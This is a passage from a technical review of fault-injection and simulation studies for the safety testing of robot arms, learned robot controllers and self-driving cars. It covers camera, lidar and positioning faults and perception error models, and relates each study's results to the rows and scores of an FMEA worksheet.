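When a robot arm works beside a person, failing the task may be the safest outcome. Ma, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications*, simulated an arm that drills and welds near two human hands. In 200 trials they either shifted the readings of one joint sensor or made them noisy, and they counted a safety violation whenever the tool came within 0.2 m of the centre of a hand. Shifted readings made the arm accelerate unexpectedly and caused violations in both drilling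 and welding. Noisy readings caused none, because the path planner usually could not find a path until the noise stopped. Meanwhile, the arm waited or skipped a step, such as drilling a hole.

Ma and colleagues count violations by recorded sample rather than by trial. About 1.2% of the samples from the trials with shifted readings were violations, but a reader can't tell from this figure how many of the 100 trials endangered a hand. The hands also stayed still, and the researchers measured distance only from the tool, although the arm's elbow can hit someone too.

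*Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) uses a simulated worker who can walk, turn and lean in 30 combinations, so a sequence of eight moves has 30⁸, or about 656 billion, possibilities. A search program tried sequences and favoured those that brought the worker close to a fast-moving robot. The researchers deliberately put a design flaw in each of three versions of a factory cell. In one, the robot's elbow stuck out into a maintenance bay. The program found the hazards more often than random movements did, but it still missed some within its 200 attempts.

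These were flaws in the layout, and the robot itself worked normally. To combine this search with fault injection, engineers would have to repeat it for every fault, because each fault changes where the robot is dangerous. They would also need a different definition of danger for an impedance-controlled arm, which works by touch, because Huck and colleagues counted any contact with a moving robot as unsafe. Huck and colleagues suggest limiting the collision force for each part of the human body instead, but left this for later because of the computing time.

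### Learned control

Newer arms may have no separate mapping or planning program to corrupt, because a single trained network, called a vision-language-action model, controls them. It takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the arm's movements. Three studies from 2026 inject faults around such models, mostly in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

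Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, introduced faults into the arm's joints. The model π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, completed 96.6% of tasks with a healthy arm and 48.4% on average with one of its seven joints locked. An FMEA needs the result for each joint, because success was 0% with one joint locked and 86.9% with another. A locked joint makes some tasks impossible, but greatly increased friction also cut success, even though a stiff joint can still reach every position. The researchers also locked a joint for a while and then released it. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the model completed the task, even though the arm was healthy again.

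In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 881,500 simulated attempts with nine models. They altered eleven properties of the robot's setup, including camera position, calibration, control rate and gripper wear, one at a time and at five levels of severity. For the eight models they tested on all the tasks, the average success rate fell from 93.2% to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest. Moving the main camera did the most harm.

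Adding noise to the arm position that the models receive changed almost nothing, apparently because they locate the arm by sight. But adding the same kind of noise, at 2 cm, to the position used by the motor controller reduced one model's success from 96% to 47%. A worksheet row for "noisy position sensor" therefore has to state which program reads the sensor.

Task success is a poor guide to harm, though. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, turned a camera image black or froze it, using π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. These are the results for π0.5 when the camera on the arm's wrist failed at the start of the task, with 150 runs per condition:

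| Outcome | Working camera | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Contact force above 100 N for at least five control steps | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

Both faults make the task fail, but the frozen image is far more dangerous because the model keeps acting on an outdated view of the scene. The timing of the fault matters, as it does for a car. When the image froze only after the gripper had closed, the success rate was 69.3%.

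A repair can improve one measure and worsen another. To handle a black image from the main camera, Suh and colleagues replaced the network's internal representation of the image with an average from normal training images. Success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which the arm disturbed other objects rose from 6.7% to 13.3%. An engineer who scored the repair by task success alone would lower the fault's severity rating even though the arm had become more likely to disturb other objects. The team also tried ten runs per condition on a physical arm. With the main camera black, nine succeeded, but in two of those nine the arm touched something it should not have.

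The studies by Cui and Suh also suggest that a position-sensor fault could be dangerous when combined with a camera failure, though neither tested this directly. Cui and colleagues found that a noisy position reading did no harm while the cameras worked. Suh and colleagues trained some models without any position reading, and with a black wrist camera the success of π0.5 fell from 21.3% to zero. An arm may therefore depend on its position sensor when a camera fails, even if the sensor looks unimportant in single-fault tests.

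The evidence on learned robots is still thin where an FMEA needs it most. The many LIBERO runs simulate scenes without people, and nearly all have one fault at a time. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats flipped bits in the network as deliberate attacks and ranks the bits to find damaging ones, so its results do not give the probability that a random memory fault would make an arm misbehave.

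## Driving with faulty cameras, lidar and position sensors

A self-driving car usually has several sensors whose measurements overlap. Cameras recognize objects, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and satellite positioning and inertial sensors track the car's position and motion. If one sensor fails, the software may be able to rely on the others, so the effect entered in the FMEA worksheet depends on the car's other sensors as well as the failed one. One of the first detailed studies used a car with only a camera, which shows the effect of faults when no other sensor can compensate.

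### From camera parts to spoiled images

In *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Secci and Ceccarelli (2020) began with an ordinary FMEA of a car's front camera. They divided the camera into five parts: the lens, the body, the Bayer filter (a grid of tiny red, green and blue filters), the image sensor, and the image signal processor, which turns raw readings into a picture. For each part, they listed the failures, their causes and their effects on the image. For example, gravel can crack the lens, a faulty shutter can turn the image black or white, and a failing processor can leave noise or coloured fringes. They had no data to score the risk of each failure, so they used simulation to find out which ones mattered.

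Secci and Ceccarelli wrote a software library that turns each camera failure into an operation on an image. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, over a square up to 25 pixels wide. A brightness failure multiplies the image by a factor from 0 (black) to 15 (almost white). Dead pixels become black dots, and a failed Bayer filter produces a greyscale image. For cracks, dirt, rain, ice and condensation, the library lays a picture of the damage over the camera image. It has 16 pictures of damaged lenses and 36 of dirt. They defined 130 versions of the failures.

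The FMEA excludes some failures. A flooded camera or a dead processor delivers no image to alter, and heat, sand and salt water can degrade an image in too many ways to choose one to simulate. The driving tests also excluded lens flare, because it depends on the sun's position relative to the moving car.

For the driving tests, they used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and a trained network that steers from one small camera image and the car's speed. They chose 17 failure versions and applied each one to every image the network received. With each version, the network drove 150 routes through a small town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians, in three kinds of weather. Including the golden runs, there were 2,700 runs, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. A run ended when the car arrived, collided or ran out of time.

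With no faults, the car collided in 4 of its 150 runs. It collided 5 times with one dead pixel and 6 times with faint stripes across the image, so these faults had little or no effect. The most harmful faults were a black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a cracked lens. Even with a black image, the car finished some straight routes because it drove straight ahead and nothing was in the way. Most collisions happened on turns. With a moderately degraded image, the network could usually detect a vehicle straight ahead but could not plot a curved path.

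Secci and Ceccarelli also ran six object detectors on recorded street images with the same failures. The cracked lenses barely affected most of them. One detector, FastBox, went from 87% to an average of 83% in average precision, a score that falls with both missed cars and false alarms. An engineer with only these scores would have rated a cracked lens as minor, although it was among the five worst failures in the driving test. The comparison is rough because the driving test used a different network, smaller images and only one of the 16 damaged lenses.

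The final FMEA has no severity scores because Secci and Ceccarelli concluded that the effects of each failure depend too much on the driving software for a single rating.

### Two sensors for the same distance

An earlier experiment shows how a second sensor can make a fault look harmless. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) tested openpilot, Comma.ai's driver-assistance software. Openpilot uses radar to keep a safe distance from the car ahead, and a camera both to stay in its lane and to estimate that distance.

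The simulated car started at 60 mph behind a slower car that sped up, slowed down or stopped. When the researchers corrupted the camera's distance estimate, none of the 557 runs in which the fault took effect ended in a hazard. When they corrupted the radar and camera distances together, 152 of 557 runs did, which they attribute mainly to the radar. The cruise control relied on the radar and used the camera only to refine the distance, so the camera's errors did not cause hazards and the camera could not compensate for the radar's errors. A worksheet would correctly list "no effect" for "wrong distance from camera", but that would not show that the car has a working backup.

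Rubaiyat and colleagues also compared two ways of timing a fault. In 5,640 guided runs, they injected it under conditions identified as dangerous in a hazard analysis, such as when the car was too close and still closing. In another 5,640 runs, they injected it at a random time. Hazards followed 35.8% of the guided faults that took effect and 29.0% of the random ones. But in 1,962 guided runs the dangerous condition never occurred, so the fault was never active. Across all guided runs, 23.3% led to a hazard, a lower rate than with random timing. The random faults also lasted until the end of the run, while the guided ones stopped when the dangerous condition did, so the two sets differ in more than when the fault began.

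These runs also provide evidence for the detection score. In the guided runs, openpilot warned the driver before 914 of 1,316 hazards and gave no warning for the other 402. The warnings came on average 2.7 to 6.1 seconds before the hazard, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with a typical driver reaction time of 1.8 seconds.

The results for bad weather are weaker evidence about openpilot, because its vision network was not public and the researchers replaced it with a simple lane detector they wrote themselves. They fed the detector recorded road images, which they shifted sideways as the simulated car moved. Simulated rain led to a hazard in 130 of 140 active runs, and simulated fog led to a hazard in none of 139.

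### Camera and lidar together

In most self-driving cars, lidar measures the distance to obstacles. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether a car with cameras and lidar can cope when one of the two is faulty. They used Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, which analyses camera images and lidar points with separate networks and then merges the results, a step called sensor fusion.

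The FADE tool uses the same five camera parts as Secci and Ceccarelli and covers 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some faults come from damage to the sensor, such as a lidar that a bumpy road has knocked out of position, and others come from outside, such as snow on the lens or pulses from another car's lidar.

For each fault, the researchers generated 100 scenarios on highways, city streets and intersections. FADE first does a golden run and drops the scenario if the healthy car already breaks a safety rule. It then tries four random versions of the fault, for example four different angles of a tilted lidar. A search program keeps the most dangerous versions, combines and alters them, and stops when the best four stay the same for three rounds. It uses two measures of danger. One is the added risk,

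I = T(golden run) − T(injected run),

where T is the shortest estimated time to collision during the run. If the closest call was 4 seconds away without the fault and 1.5 seconds with it, the added risk is 2.5 seconds. The other measure is how far the car's path departs from its path in the golden run.

A safety violation can be a collision, speeding, running a red light, blocking another road user, or failing to reach a destination that the healthy car reached. The researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times. These are the average numbers of violations over 100 scenarios for the problems that can affect either sensor:

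| Problem | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Rain on the sensor | 10.2 | 85.8 (rain or snow) |
| Snow on the sensor | 22.6 | 85.8 (rain or snow) |

Apollo almost entirely masked seven of the 16 camera faults. These were a tilted or displaced camera, mist, dust, ice, dirt inside the camera and changes in lens brightness, and each caused at most 2.7 violations. Faults that destroyed the outlines of objects were more serious. A broken lens caused 34.2 violations, colour noise 33.3, a covered lens 25.8 and blur 25.0. Apollo did not mask any lidar fault. The mildest, noise from the lidar's circuits, caused 51.0 violations, and electromagnetic interference caused 87.4.

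According to Tian and colleagues, Apollo uses lidar points directly to find and avoid obstacles, while the camera mostly helps to identify them. Tilting the lidar is probably so damaging partly because a forward tilt of one degree makes a point 50 m ahead appear 0.87 m too high or too low, which is more than half the height of an ordinary car. Tilting the camera by the same angle only shifts the picture slightly, and the lidar still supplies the distance.

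Fusion also cannot mask a fault in the only sensor that has the needed information. A colour shift in the camera caused 9.4 violations, all involving traffic lights. Apollo mistook a green light for red when the image had a reddish tint, and stopped at the intersection. When the tint was yellowish, it mistook a yellow light for green and drove through. Lidar does not measure the colour of a traffic light, so it could not correct either mistake.

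The counts in the table are not probabilities, because FADE searches for dangerous versions of each fault. A count of 95 violations means that it found such versions in nearly every scenario, but a randomly tilted lidar might cause trouble less often. Random sampling found clearly fewer violations in the same number of tries. The counts also treat a car that stops safely and never arrives the same as one that hits a pedestrian. Tian and colleagues leave the severity of violations to later work, so the counts do not yet provide severity scores.

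Worn lasers and circuit noise caused fewer violations than most other lidar faults. Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo adapts to gradual ageing by trusting the lidar less, but each run had a fault of fixed strength, so none of them simulated gradual ageing. Some of the differences are also small, such as 60.8 violations for weakened or missing laser beams compared with 65.7 for strong light.

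### Silence and noise

A faulty sensor can stop sending data or keep sending wrong data. *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos et al., 2025) compares these two failures for lidar, satellite positioning and an inertial unit. The inertial unit has an accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measures how fast the car is turning, and it combines their readings to estimate the car's orientation.

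They connected CARLA to Autoware, open-source driving software, and altered the sensor data on its way from the simulator to the software. They left out the camera because it did not work in their version of Autoware, and they ignored traffic lights. A simulated van drove one city route with a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and an intersection without lights. Each fault started when the van reached one of five points on the route and lasted until the end of the run. Because faults were triggered by position rather than time, a fault meant for the crossing always began there, even if the van was late.

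Real sensors are always slightly noisy, so Matos and colleagues did 25 golden runs with normal amounts of noise, and the van completed all of them. They then did 50 runs with a fault, one for each sensor, fault type and starting point:

| Sensor | Stops sending data | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 runs out of time |
| Gyroscope | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 lane departure, 1 run out of time |
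| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation estimate | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

When the lidar went silent, the van kept driving until it hit a vehicle or pedestrian, but when the lidar was noisy, the van stopped. For the gyroscope, noise was worse than silence because of how Autoware works out the van's position. It matches lidar scans to a stored three-dimensional map and combines the result with the other sensors' measurements in a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to measurements assumed to be more reliable. The filter carries on with the lidar matches if the gyroscope sends nothing, but if the gyroscope sends wrong turning rates, the filter uses them between matches and the van weaves.

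The map matching also explains why the van could drive without satellite positioning, whereas the urban car in Tecnalia's tests could lose it for only 177 ms. Autoware needed satellite positioning mainly to find its starting position. Matos and colleagues warn that satellite positioning would matter more on an open highway, where the lidar has few buildings to match to the map.

Because the van behaved erratically with a noisy gyroscope, they repeated that fault five more times at each starting point. The 25 extra runs ended in 14 collisions, 5 lane departures and 6 timeouts. No run succeeded, but at every starting point the outcome varied between runs. Based on a single run, the worksheet could therefore have listed either "collision" or "stops".

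The researchers did not repeat the faults that the van tolerated. If all five starting points were equally risky, five successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of more than 40%. The article describes silence as a fault of the whole inertial unit, so the 15 successes with a silent inertial sensor, listed in the gyroscope, accelerometer and orientation rows, may come from the same experiment done three times.

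### One row, filled in

Severe lidar noise can serve as a complete row in an FMEA worksheet because Matos and colleagues state what they expected it to do. Their study does not use a worksheet, but it supplies most of the entries.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | Lidar: detects obstacles and locates the van on its map |
| Failure mode | Severe noise in the measured points |
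| Possible causes | Electronic interference, dust, rain, difficult surfaces |
| Injected fault | Random shifts of 2% to 10% of each point's distance, from the starting point to the end of the run |
| Scenario | City route, with the fault starting at five different places |
| Golden run | Noise below 2%: all five runs completed |
| Expected effect | The software misperceives the scene, misses obstacles or no longer matches the map |
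| Simulated effect | The van stops and runs out of time in all five runs, with no collision or lane departure |
| Severity | Not scored. Matos and colleagues count a stop as a safe failure |
| Occurrence | Needs data from real lidars |
| Detection | Unknown |

The expected effect, missed obstacles, would normally suggest a high severity score. The simulated effect suggests a lower score, at least on slow city streets. On a highway, a van that stops in its lane could be hit from behind, so an engineer would need separate highway runs before using the lower score there.

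The detection entry is unknown because the researchers recorded what the van did, not what happened inside Autoware. The software may have recognized that its lidar was unreliable and stopped on purpose, or it may have mistaken the scattered points for obstacles and found no way through. In the second case, a slightly different noise pattern might not stop the van. Matos and colleagues plan to monitor Autoware's internal modules in later work.

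A lidar that stops sending data needs its own row in the FMEA table, because its simulated effect is a collision. Autoware has health checks that can slow or stop the vehicle when a sensor drops data, so an engineer relying on the software's description might have expected a safe stop here too. A single row for "lidar fails" would have to combine the collision with the safe stop.

### Does the corruption resemble the fault?

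All these results depend on how the researchers translated a physical fault into altered data. Some translations are simple. Tilting a lidar rotates every measured point by the same angle, so a rotation of the simulated points should be close to what a tilted lidar would deliver. Rain on a lens is much harder. Tian and colleagues draw random streaks on the image and compute each pixel under a streak as

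new value = t × old value + (1 − t) × noise,

where t is the transparency of the streak and the noise stands for distorted light. With a transparency of 0.7, a pixel of brightness 200 and a noise value of 100 gives 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. A real drop acts as a small lens and shows a distorted image of another part of the scene. A network could mistake that for an object, which is less likely with random noise.

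The choice of formula can greatly change the result. Tian and colleagues compared FADE's corruptions with similar ones from an earlier benchmark, using the same scenarios and the same search. Misalignment of the camera and lidar together caused 52.5 violations with the benchmark's version and 95.9 with FADE's. Excess brightness in the camera caused 9.6 and 28.1, respectively. They present this as evidence that FADE is better at finding violations, but a fault model that causes more violations may be too harsh, and the comparison does not show which version is closer to a real fault.

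They also tested part of this on a real car running Apollo. They picked five problems that had caused many violations in simulation and tried to reproduce ten violations of each, repeating the selection five times. To match the simulated faults, they covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered coloured confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a strong flashlight at the front of the car. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

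| Fault on the real car | Simulated violations that happened again |
|---|---|
| Camera lens partly covered | 60% |
| Spots on the camera lens | 62% |
| Lidar moved | 80% |
| Lidar tilted | 82% |
| Strong light on camera and lidar | 92% |

About four in ten of the simulated camera violations did not happen on the real car, so the simulation probably overstates how dangerous these camera faults are. The researchers could not find faults that are dangerous on the road but harmless in simulation, because they tried only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation. The masked faults, such as a tilted camera or mist on the lens, remain untested on the road. The researchers also used paper and confetti to copy the simulated pictures, so the test shows that Apollo reacts to such pictures in a similar way on a real car, but not that mud or a cracked lens would look like them.

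The other driving studies have no physical check. Secci and Ceccarelli used the same overlay for every frame of a run, but real raindrops move and dirt looks different when the sun is low. The network had also trained on images with missing pixels, blur, noise and altered colours. This may partly explain why it coped well with dead pixels, although blur and noise still caused some of its worst failures.

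Matos and colleagues acknowledge that their random noise is only a starting point. Rain, fog and snow add stray points to lidar data and remove real ones, while inertial sensors tend to drift. Satellite positioning in a city can be wrong in the same direction for some time because signals bounce off buildings. A filter partly cancels random errors around the true value, but not a steady error. The van's tolerance of satellite noise is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a steady error of 10 m.

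The size of the noise is also uncertain. Matos and colleagues describe their severe satellite-positioning noise, 0.0002 degrees, as an error of about 10 m, but 0.0002 degrees of latitude is about 22 m. If the software received the larger error, it tolerates more noise than they report. They treat a lidar error of up to 2% of the distance as normal, which allows an error of 1 m at 50 m. Makers of car lidars usually quote errors of a few centimetres, so the "severe" noise of 2% to 10% may be harsher than most real malfunctions. Matos and colleagues plan to compare their results with physical experiments and recordings of real sensor faults.

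### A shared list of sensor faults

Each of these groups made its own fault list, and none of the lists covers camera, lidar and radar together. A group at Politecnico di Milano has released a toolkit that does. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, provide 94 fault routines, 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They sort the faults by origin:

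- Hardware faults are physical damage, ageing or electrical problems, such as dead pixels or a weakening laser.
- Environmental faults come from outside, such as fog or interference.
- Calibration faults are errors in alignment or in the sensor's internal settings.
- Software faults arise in the sensor's own processing, before any driving software sees the data.
- Synergistic faults combine several causes.

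This order helps decide which standard applies. The researchers assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262, and environmental faults to ISO 21448.

Each fault has four severity levels and can occur in bursts of consecutive faulty frames. The toolkit labels every frame with the fault's category, the affected part of the sensor and the severity. Engineers can use these labels to check whether a fault detector raises an alarm at the right frame and identifies the right cause. The results are evidence for the detection score.

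The toolkit does not yet provide evidence for the effect entry in an FMEA, because Possenti and colleagues demonstrate it on recorded camera, lidar and radar data from the Boreas dataset, not in a closed loop. Its routines imitate the symptoms of a fault rather than the physics behind it, so it is unclear how closely a given severity level matches a fault in a real sensor.

To learn what a fault does to the car, engineers would have to connect the routines to a simulator, for instance at the point where Matos and colleagues altered the data between CARLA and Autoware. They could then use bursts of increasing length to measure how long a lidar can go without sending data before the car becomes unsafe, much as Tecnalia's researchers measured this limit for an automated car's steering. Matos and colleagues left every fault on until the end of the run, and Secci and Ceccarelli altered every frame,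 so neither study could measure such a limit for any sensor.

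## Injecting perception errors instead of faulty images

To test how a dirty lens affects a car's driving, a simulator has to generate images realistic enough for the car's network, with dirt that resembles real dirt. Engineers can avoid both requirements by leaving out the images. The simulator already has a list of the true positions of all cars and pedestrians. A perception error model turns this into the flawed list that a real perception system would probably have reported, and the driving software acts on the flawed list.

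Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) explain in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* that a stand-in for the detector can work if it makes the same errors in the same situations, even if its internal workings differ. Rendering and analysing images would also increase the computation needed for the simulation about tenfold.

In the invented example of the missed obstacle, the engineers assumed a gap of four frames. In a perception error model, such numbers come from recordings of a real system.

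### Fitting the model to recordings

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, define the model in general terms. They write W for the true objects around the car and S&P for its sensing and perception, so that

perceived list = S&P(W) = W + E,

where E stands for all the errors, such as missing objects, invented objects and wrong positions. The driving policy DP, the software that decides how to drive, receives only the perceived list. The car's response is therefore R = DP(W + E). A perception error model (PEM) is any function that approximates the first step:

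PEM(W) ≈ S&P(W).

The definition does not mention cameras or lidar, so engineers can swap one set of sensors for another without changing the rest of the simulation.

Piazzoni and colleagues took their recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 drives in Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Annotators had marked the true objects twice a second. The researchers replayed the raw sensor data through the perception part of Apollo, the Baidu software that Tian and colleagues tested, and paired the objects it reported with the marked ones. A reported object could be paired with a marked one up to 10 m away.

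Their model first decides whether each object appears on the list. It uses a Markov chain with two states, detected and missed, in which the chance of the next state depends only on the present one. Two probabilities describe the chain: the chance of losing a detected object by the next step, and the chance of finding a missed one again. Both come from counting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recordings contain 200 steps that start with a car detected, and Apollo has lost the car by the end of 10 of them. The chance of losing a car is then 0.05. If 40 steps start with a car missed and Apollo finds it again in 10, the chance of finding it is 0.25. Together these give

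miss rate = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25) = 17%,

average gap = 1 / 0.25 = 4 steps, or 2 seconds.

If a simulator applied the same two probabilities in steps of 0.1 seconds, the miss rate would stay the same but the average gap would shrink to 0.4 seconds.

If an object appears on the list, the model shifts its position by an error in distance (as a ratio) and an error in direction (in degrees), drawn from a joint normal distribution. This distribution has five parameters (two means, two spreads and a correlation), so the model has seven in total, including the two probabilities of the Markov chain.

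Apollo detects near, unobstructed objects best, so the researchers estimated the seven parameters separately for each cell of a grid around the car. A cell covers a 30-degree sector, a 10 m band of distance and one of four levels of visibility. Some cells contain few recorded objects or none, so a smoothing method pulls each cell's estimates towards the average of its neighbours, most strongly where there is little data.

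Later work, such as *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), also reduces perception errors to missed objects and measurement noise.

### Driving on the flawed list

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted three versions of the model by giving Apollo only the front camera data, only the lidar data, or the camera, lidar and radar data together. They connected each version to Apollo's driving software in the SVL simulator. In one scenario a pedestrian stepped into the road, in another the car came up behind a slower vehicle, and the third combined the two. They ran each version 500 times in each scenario, because the errors are random, and added 250 golden runs per scenario. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or vehicle, a distance they consider as serious as a collision.

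| Scenario | Front camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

For an FMEA, the camera column shows the effect of losing both lidar and radar. The zeros are still compatible with a true close-call rate of about 0.6%, since each comes from 500 runs. The combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian alone because Apollo drove more slowly behind the other vehicle.

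In the pedestrian scenario, all three versions detected the pedestrian about equally often, so the camera's miss rate would not have predicted the 99.2%. The camera version failed because its position errors were so large that Apollo did not predict the collision. At 40 m, for example, an error of 3 degrees shifts a pedestrian's estimated position 2.1 m to one side, which may be outside the car's path.

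Position errors had seemed harmless in the group's earlier experiments. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) randomly shifted the perceived position of a jaywalking pedestrian, with a spread of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction, and the car's clearance hardly changed. That noise averaged zero, so the driving software could partly smooth it out. The fitted model can also contain a steady bias, which smoothing does not remove. This may explain why the results differed, although the two studies also used different versions of Apollo.

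The researchers consider a perception error model valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Checking this for a model fitted to real recordings would require physical tests, which they did not do. In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) made the comparison entirely inside the CARLA simulator. They trained a small network to imitate two lidar detectors, then ran the same driving tasks with the detectors and with the network. The network matched the detectors' behaviour more closely than simpler error models did, and it cut computing time by a factor of 20. This shows that such a network can replace a detector in simulation, but the detectors ran on simulated lidar data.

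### Many short gaps or one long one

Piazzoni and colleagues modelled detection as a chain because a miss rate doesn't show how the misses are spread over time. For example, the invented car from the first section travels at 20 m/s, processes 10 frames a second, and has 40 m to stop. Suppose the network misses 4 of the first 20 frames, a miss rate of 20%.

If the misses are in the first four frames, the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. If they are in frames 1, 6, 11 and 16, and the car keeps braking once it has started, only the first miss delays braking, and the car stops 4.7 m before the obstacle. If the software instead releases the brakes at every miss, the car stops 0.1 m before the obstacle.

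The chain turns this into probabilities. Take two detectors that both miss 20% of frames. The first misses each frame independently, so its gaps last 1.25 frames on average. The second has a 2.5% chance per frame of losing the obstacle and a 10% chance of finding it again, so its gaps last 10 frames on average. The car crashes if the detector misses too many frames in a row from the start:

| Speed | Missed frames that cause a crash | Crash probability, independent misses | Crash probability, persistent misses |
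|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 32 | practically 0 | 0.8% |
| 15 m/s | 15 | practically 0 | 4.6% |
| 20 m/s | 4 | 0.16% | 14.6% |

At 20 m/s the second detector is about 90 times as dangerous as the first (0.2 × 0.9³ compared with 0.2⁴), but both would get the same score on a test that only counts missed frames.

The 2020 experiments showed the same pattern with Apollo. The simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light while the researchers varied the detection rate (the share of time Apollo detected the vehicle) and the average length of the gaps in detection. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps had a much stronger effect, and with short enough gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

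Short interruptions can still be dangerous. In another test from 2020, Apollo detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to recognize that it was the same pedestrian. As the chance of this approached 50%, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. The researchers designed this test to reproduce the failures behind an experimental self-driving car's fatal crash in 2018. Position is enough for the software to react to an obstacle already in its lane, but it also needs an unbroken track to anticipate one that is still approaching.

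Flickering detections can also make a car brake erratically. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when detections appeared and disappeared between consecutive frames, the car repeatedly switched between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs. A worksheet that records only collisions would omit this effect, even though a driver close behind might not react in time.

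Some real detection gaps last much longer than those in these examples. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three perception systems on recorded drives. In one nuScenes scene, a system that combines camera and lidar missed the car directly ahead for 38 annotated frames, or about 19 seconds. In another dataset, it missed a car in the recording car's lane for about 16 seconds. The system was not driving the recording car, so these cases do not show what a self-driving car would have done.

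A Markov chain will seldom produce such gaps. With the 0.25 chance of recovery from the counting example, a gap of 16 seconds would occur about once in 7,500 gaps. In the chain, a car that has been missing for ten seconds is as likely to reappear as one that vanished half a second ago. A real detector may miss a particular car because of its colour or shape, and it will then probably go on missing it. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that colour and material affect detection, but their model includes neither.

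### What the recordings leave out

The method makes thousands of runs feasible and bases the error rates on measurements, but those measurements cover only what the recording cars encountered. Smoothing gives a cell with no recorded objects the average of its neighbouring cells, so the simulator has an error rate even for situations that never occurred in the data. The cells also ignore weather and object type. A child and a lorry at the same place and visibility have the same miss rate, and so does an overturned trailer, even if none appears in the recordings.

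Even the measured miss rate depends on how far a report can be from an object and still count as detecting it. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if the nearest report is more than 2 m away, while Piazzoni and colleagues allow 10 m. A car reported 5 m from its true position is therefore a miss in the first study and a position error in the second. An engineer who combined the miss rate from one study with the position errors from the other could count the same error twice.

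The fitted model also cannot invent objects, because it only alters real ones. Sadeghi and colleagues' imitation has the same limit, so neither can be used to fill in the "phantom obstacle" row of an FMEA worksheet. Phantoms are common in the recordings that Kaul and colleagues analysed. On nuScenes, the three perception systems each missed between 3,252 and 3,865 cars for at least one frame and reported between 3,440 and 40,172 phantom cars. The phantom counts include even very uncertain detections, many of which a car's software might ignore. Still, one phantom stayed about 20 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds, and Kaul and colleagues estimate that reacting to it would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s.

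The study by Kaul and colleagues can also help engineers choose which errors to inject. They calculate how hard the car would have had to brake because of each missed object, and how much speed it would have lost because of each phantom. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fall below their thresholds for a critical error. The rest still need checking, because the calculation ignores lanes. Roughly 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes that were rated critical were not in the recording car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find candidates, not to replace closed-loop tests.

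Errors can also depend on the whole scene. If a detector misses each of three pedestrians crossing together 10% of the time, an error model that treats the misses as independent gives a 0.1% chance of missing all three at once. But if low sun causes the misses, the detector may lose all three together, and the chance could be close to 10%.

*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares models that use increasing amounts of context. The simplest assumes perfect perception. Others add the same random noise to every object, or noise that depends on the object's size and movement. The last gives a network a top-down drawing of the scene, with the road map, all road users and the areas hidden from view, and the network predicts the complete list of objects that the real system would report. This model performed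 best, and it can produce phantoms as well as misses. A test engineer can still sketch a new scene for it in minutes. But its errors are harder to interpret than those of a model with seven parameters per cell, and an engineer cannot easily make it produce a detection gap of exactly two seconds.

### Adding the causes

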